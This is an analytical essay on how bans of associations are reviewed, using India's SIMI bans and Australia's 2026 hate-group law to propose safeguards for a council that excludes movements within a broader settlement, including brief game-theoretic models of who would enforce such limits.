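Under India's Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act of 1967, the government announces a ban on an association and states its grounds. It must then refer the ban to a tribunal of one High Court judge, even if the association hasn't challenged it. The tribunal gives the association 30 days to object, holds an inquiry, and must confirm or cancel the ban within six months of the announcement, according to the text in Vidhi Judicial's *The Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, 1967* (1967). A confirmed ban lasts five years, up from two before 2013.

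Judges have sometimes decided against the government. In *Jamaat-e-Islami Hind vs. Union of India* (Verma, 1994), the Supreme Court overturned the ban on a Muslim organisation because the tribunal had accepted officials' summaries of intelligence reports without testing whether they were credible. But by the time the Court ruled, the two-year ban had almost expired.

The ban on the Students' Islamic Movement of India (SIMI) is a less encouraging example. The government first imposed it in September 2001 and kept renewing it. Rediff's *Delhi High Court lifts ban on SIMI* (2008) reports that on 5 August 2008 Justice Geeta Mittal refused to confirm the latest renewal, finding the government's material insufficient in a 267-page judgment. According to IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, she found no fresh evidence to justify extending the ban. Tehelka's *A Judge Stirs A Hornet's Nest*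 adds that the government gave no grounds for the ban in its notice, although the Act requires them.

Her decision never took effect. The next day the government told the Supreme Court that lifting the ban would do "irreparable harm" to its hunt for terrorists, and the court suspended her order (Business Standard's *Govt moves fast, gets stay on order lifting ban on SIMI*). Tehelka reports that SIMI's lawyers learned of their victory from television and that nobody had yet sent them the order. The ban was still in force in February 2010, when the government issued a new one. An affidavit published by the legal news site Verdictum lists further bans in 2012, 2014 and 2019, and another followed in 2024. Tribunals have confirmed eight of the nine bans since 2001, all except the one Mittal refused to confirm.

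SIMI's former president, Shahid Badr Falahi, appealed against the first three confirmations of the ban. He wrote that the Supreme Court hadn't heard any of the appeals (Kafila's *The ban on SIMI and Indian democracy*, 2010). When his lawyer brought the third, a judge asked, "Every time we confirm a ban you come back?" The lawyer explained that the court hadn't yet confirmed anything (Tehelka's *The Kafka Project*). Each renewal started a new case while the old ones were still pending. A settlement could prevent this by forbidding the council to renew an exclusion while an appeal against it is overdue.

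Another question is what evidence should justify a renewal. *Rehearsed Truths*, a study of the 2019 tribunals by the civil liberties group PUDR, discusses their use of cases from outside the ban period. If old evidence is always enough, the review can only end in renewal. But requiring new misconduct also has a weakness, because a dangerous group may be quiet only because the ban works.

Say a council is 80% sure that a movement is dangerous. Harmless movements always stay quiet, and so do 90% of dangerous ones while they are excluded. A quiet year then lowers the probability of danger only to

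(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 78%

Suppose the council restores some of the movement's freedom under supervision, and only 40% of dangerous movements would stay quiet in those conditions. A quiet year would lower the probability that the movement is dangerous to 62%, which is below the 75% threshold even for a reversible exclusion. So a reviewer who can't decide should be able to order this kind of trial.

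### Australia's law on hate groups

In December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The government responded with a law that lets it ban "prohibited hate groups" that don't meet the definition of a terrorist organisation. The Law Council of Australia's submission on the draft dated 15 January, *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism Bill 2026* (2026), raised rule-of-law concerns about the listing criteria. The Parliament of Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Bill 2026* (2026) records that both Houses passed the bill on 20 January, the day the government introduced it.

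A minister acts on advice from the security agency ASIO. *Australia bans a neo-Nazi network under new law that criminalizes hate groups* (The New Indian Express) reports that the criteria include engaging in or advocating hate crimes, and behaviour that could increase the risk of violence. The group need not have a conviction. The minister also needn't warn the group or hear its side, because under the law the minister "is not required to observe any requirements of procedural fairness", a clause quoted in *Hate Speech on Trial* (Interest of Justice, 2026), a blog that campaigns against the law.

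The blog claims that there is no court review either, but the Attorney-General's Department's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Act 2026* states that groups can appeal against a listing in court. The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Judges can still ask whether the minister stayed within his powers, but they can hardly overturn a listing because he didn't give the group a hearing, when Parliament said he didn't have to. A group that had no chance to reply has also put nothing on the record for the judges to compare with ASIO's advice.

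The government banned the Islamist party Hizb ut-Tahrir in March 2026 and a neo-Nazi network, now called White Australia, in May. The minister, Tony Burke, said of the second ban, "None of this will stop bigoted people from having horrific ideologies," but he wanted to stop them from organising. White Australia asked the High Court to protect it from the law until the court had ruled on whether the law was constitutional, saying it would otherwise become "extinct". The court refused in June (J-Wire's *Neo-Nazis lose court bid for stay on hate group listing* (2026)). It heard the main challenge in September and reserved its judgment, so even if the group wins, it may have no members left by then.

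### Short exclusions in an emergency

Some threats require action before a full hearing. India's Act normally delays a ban until the tribunal confirms it, but the government can make it effective at once if it gives written reasons. A council could have a similar power to impose an interim exclusion of, say, 60 days. During that time, the council would freeze the movement's weapons and resources, leave its members free to speak, and have to complete the first four stages of the ordinary procedure. If it didn't finish in time, the exclusion would end automatically.

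A temporary measure can become permanent. In November 1974, after bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs, Britain's Parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act in two days, banning the IRA. The Act's title included the words "Temporary Provisions", and it was due to last six months. Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, usually a year at a time, until permanent legislation took over. Members could have let it expire each time, but the IRA was still planting bombs or had only recently stopped.

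A time limit therefore needs a limit on renewals. The council should not be able to impose a second interim exclusion on the same facts, and the settlement could cap the total at perhaps 120 days in five years. If a real emergency lasts longer, the council would have to prove its case to the standard required for a reversible exclusion.

### When the council loses

A council that loses before a reviewer can exclude the same people again on new grounds, as the EU did with Kadi and the People's Mojahedin. Sometimes it will have a good reason. Bombs had exploded in Bangalore and Ahmedabad days before Mittal's ruling, and some people speculated that SIMI was involved. Evidence of SIMI's involvement could have justified a new ban, with new notice and a new hearing, but it couldn't have made the old evidence any stronger. The council should have to bring every ground it knows of in its first case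 and, in later cases, rely only on facts it couldn't reasonably have found earlier.

The council can also stall by getting a reviewer's order suspended. A suspension may be right if a mistake would be catastrophic, but whoever grants it should hear both sides first and set an end date. Otherwise the suspension can outlast the ban it was meant to protect, as happened with SIMI.

If the rules block what the council wants to do, it may try to change them. The Long War Journal's *Australia bans Hizb ut Tahrir under new hate laws* (2026) reports that Hizb ut-Tahrir had had ASIO's attention for years without meeting the legal threshold for a ban. The new law lowered the threshold, and the government banned the group within seven weeks. When a legislature changes its criteria with a particular group in mind, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it honestly found the old criteria too narrow or fitted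 the new ones to that group.

In 1950 the Australian Parliament dissolved the Communist Party by statute and gave the government power to declare other organisations unlawful. The High Court struck the law down in 1951 because Parliament couldn't give itself power over the party merely by asserting that the party was dangerous. The prime minister, Robert Menzies, then asked voters to change the constitution, and they narrowly refused. White Australia's lawyers now argue that the 2026 law is too similar to the 1950 law, according to *Hate Speech Laws Hit the High Court* in A Sense of Place Magazine, another partisan blog.

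New legislation can also improve a procedure. In 2010 the High Court struck down part of a South Australian law under which a minister declared motorcycle gangs to be criminal organisations and magistrates had to restrict their members. The state's *Serious and Organised Crime (Control) (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2012* (2012) gave the power to make declarations to judges and included provisions on public notice, submissions, reasons, duration and revocation. A settlement could allow such procedural changes at any time. But it could apply looser criteria for exclusion only to conduct after the change, and only if the parties adopted those criteria before anyone proposed a target.

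Even a council that obeys the reviewer can't make everyone else do so. In *Australian government passes new hate crime legislation*, the law firm HSF Kramer tells businesses that the 2026 Act has implications for whom they deal with across their supply chains. A bank that earns $100 a year from a customer and could lose $1 million by serving a banned group will refuse him if it sees more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that he belongs to one, and an old database entry is enough to raise that much suspicion. In 2017 the company behind World-Check, a database banks use to screen customers, apologised to a London mosque and paid it £10,000 in damages for linking it to terrorism, though the mosque had never been on an official list. A council could give cleared people a certificate and promise not to punish anyone who relies on it, which would remove the bank's reason to refuse them.

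### Who would make the council obey

A reviewer cannot force the council to comply, so her rulings depend on what the other parties do when the council ignores her. Weingast (2014), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (first published in 1997), models this as a coordination problem. In a simple version, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one. If he takes the first group's property, it can resist, but resistance brings further losses and succeeds only if the second group joins in. The second group has lost nothing and would rather stay out, and the ruler can ensure that it does by giving it a share of what he took. The first group expects no help, so it gives in.

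If the ruler and the two groups will deal with each other for a long time, the second group may help the first now so that the first will help it later. A ruler who expects this does best to respect both groups' rights, so the limits on his power hold without outside enforcement. But the groups must first agree on what counts as a breach, which they are unlikely to do on their own because he treats them differently. A constitution or pact can settle this in advance.

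In a settlement, much depends on what happens to the excluded party's share. Take four parties with 25% each, and suppose the council wrongly excludes one and divides its share among the rest. A bystander who does nothing then holds 33⅓%, but may be excluded in turn with probability π. If it joins a successful resistance, it keeps its 25%, pays a cost of 2 points and removes the risk. Resistance is worthwhile when

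25 − 2 > 33⅓ × (1 − π), or π > 31%

If a trustee holds the excluded share instead, the bystander has only 25% to lose and nothing to gain, and resistance is worthwhile once π exceeds 8%. So besides keeping the share safe for its owners, a trust gives the other parties less reason to stay passive.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the coordination account to legal order in general. On this view, fixed dates have an advantage over standards like "fair hearing", because the parties can disagree about whether a hearing was fair, but all of them can see that an exclusion expired on 1 March and that the council is still enforcing it.

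The argument relies on the ruler's need for support, as does *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008). In that paper, a leader has to promise his supporters rewards before they will fight for him. They believe him only if they could act together to depose him if he cheated one of them, so he has a reason to let them meet and to accept limits.

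A party that controlled a decisive technology, such as weapons that need no soldiers and could defeat all its rivals at once, wouldn't need to reward supporters. In the example above, the bystander would lose 2 points by resisting and achieve nothing, no matter how likely it was to be the next victim. The party with the technology might still obey a reviewer out of conscience, or because its own members disagreed, but the others couldn't force it to. They would have to divide control of the technology before anyone had it, for instance by making it work only with the consent of several parties. It is unclear whether they could build such a safeguard, or trust one that someone else had built.

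### Exclusions that nobody can review

A ruling that the council ignores today may still take effect later if the balance of power changes, but it can't help a group that has ceased to exist by then. Similarly, Innocent IV's review of the Talmud could not have restored the copies already burned in Paris, whatever his legate found.

An exclusion can be corrected later only if the people who hold the excluded values survive and can still speak to one another, somebody keeps their texts and the council's evidence, and their share of resources remains unspent. A council that kills them, alters their minds or uses up their resources has made its decision final, even if the rules promise a review every six months. Scattering them may also make the decision final, since a religion that parents can't teach may disappear within two generations.

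Value systems whose supporters want to bring new beings into existence are a partial exception. A council that excludes the "worthy successor" view can postpone the successors without harming any of them, and a later reviewer can let the view's supporters create them if the resources and knowledge are still there. Even then, a share held in trust for a very long time shrinks, because the expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach.

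If the council claims that it can't contain a movement without destroying it, a later reviewer could only say whether the council was right. Every question the reviewer would have asked must therefore be answered before the council acts.
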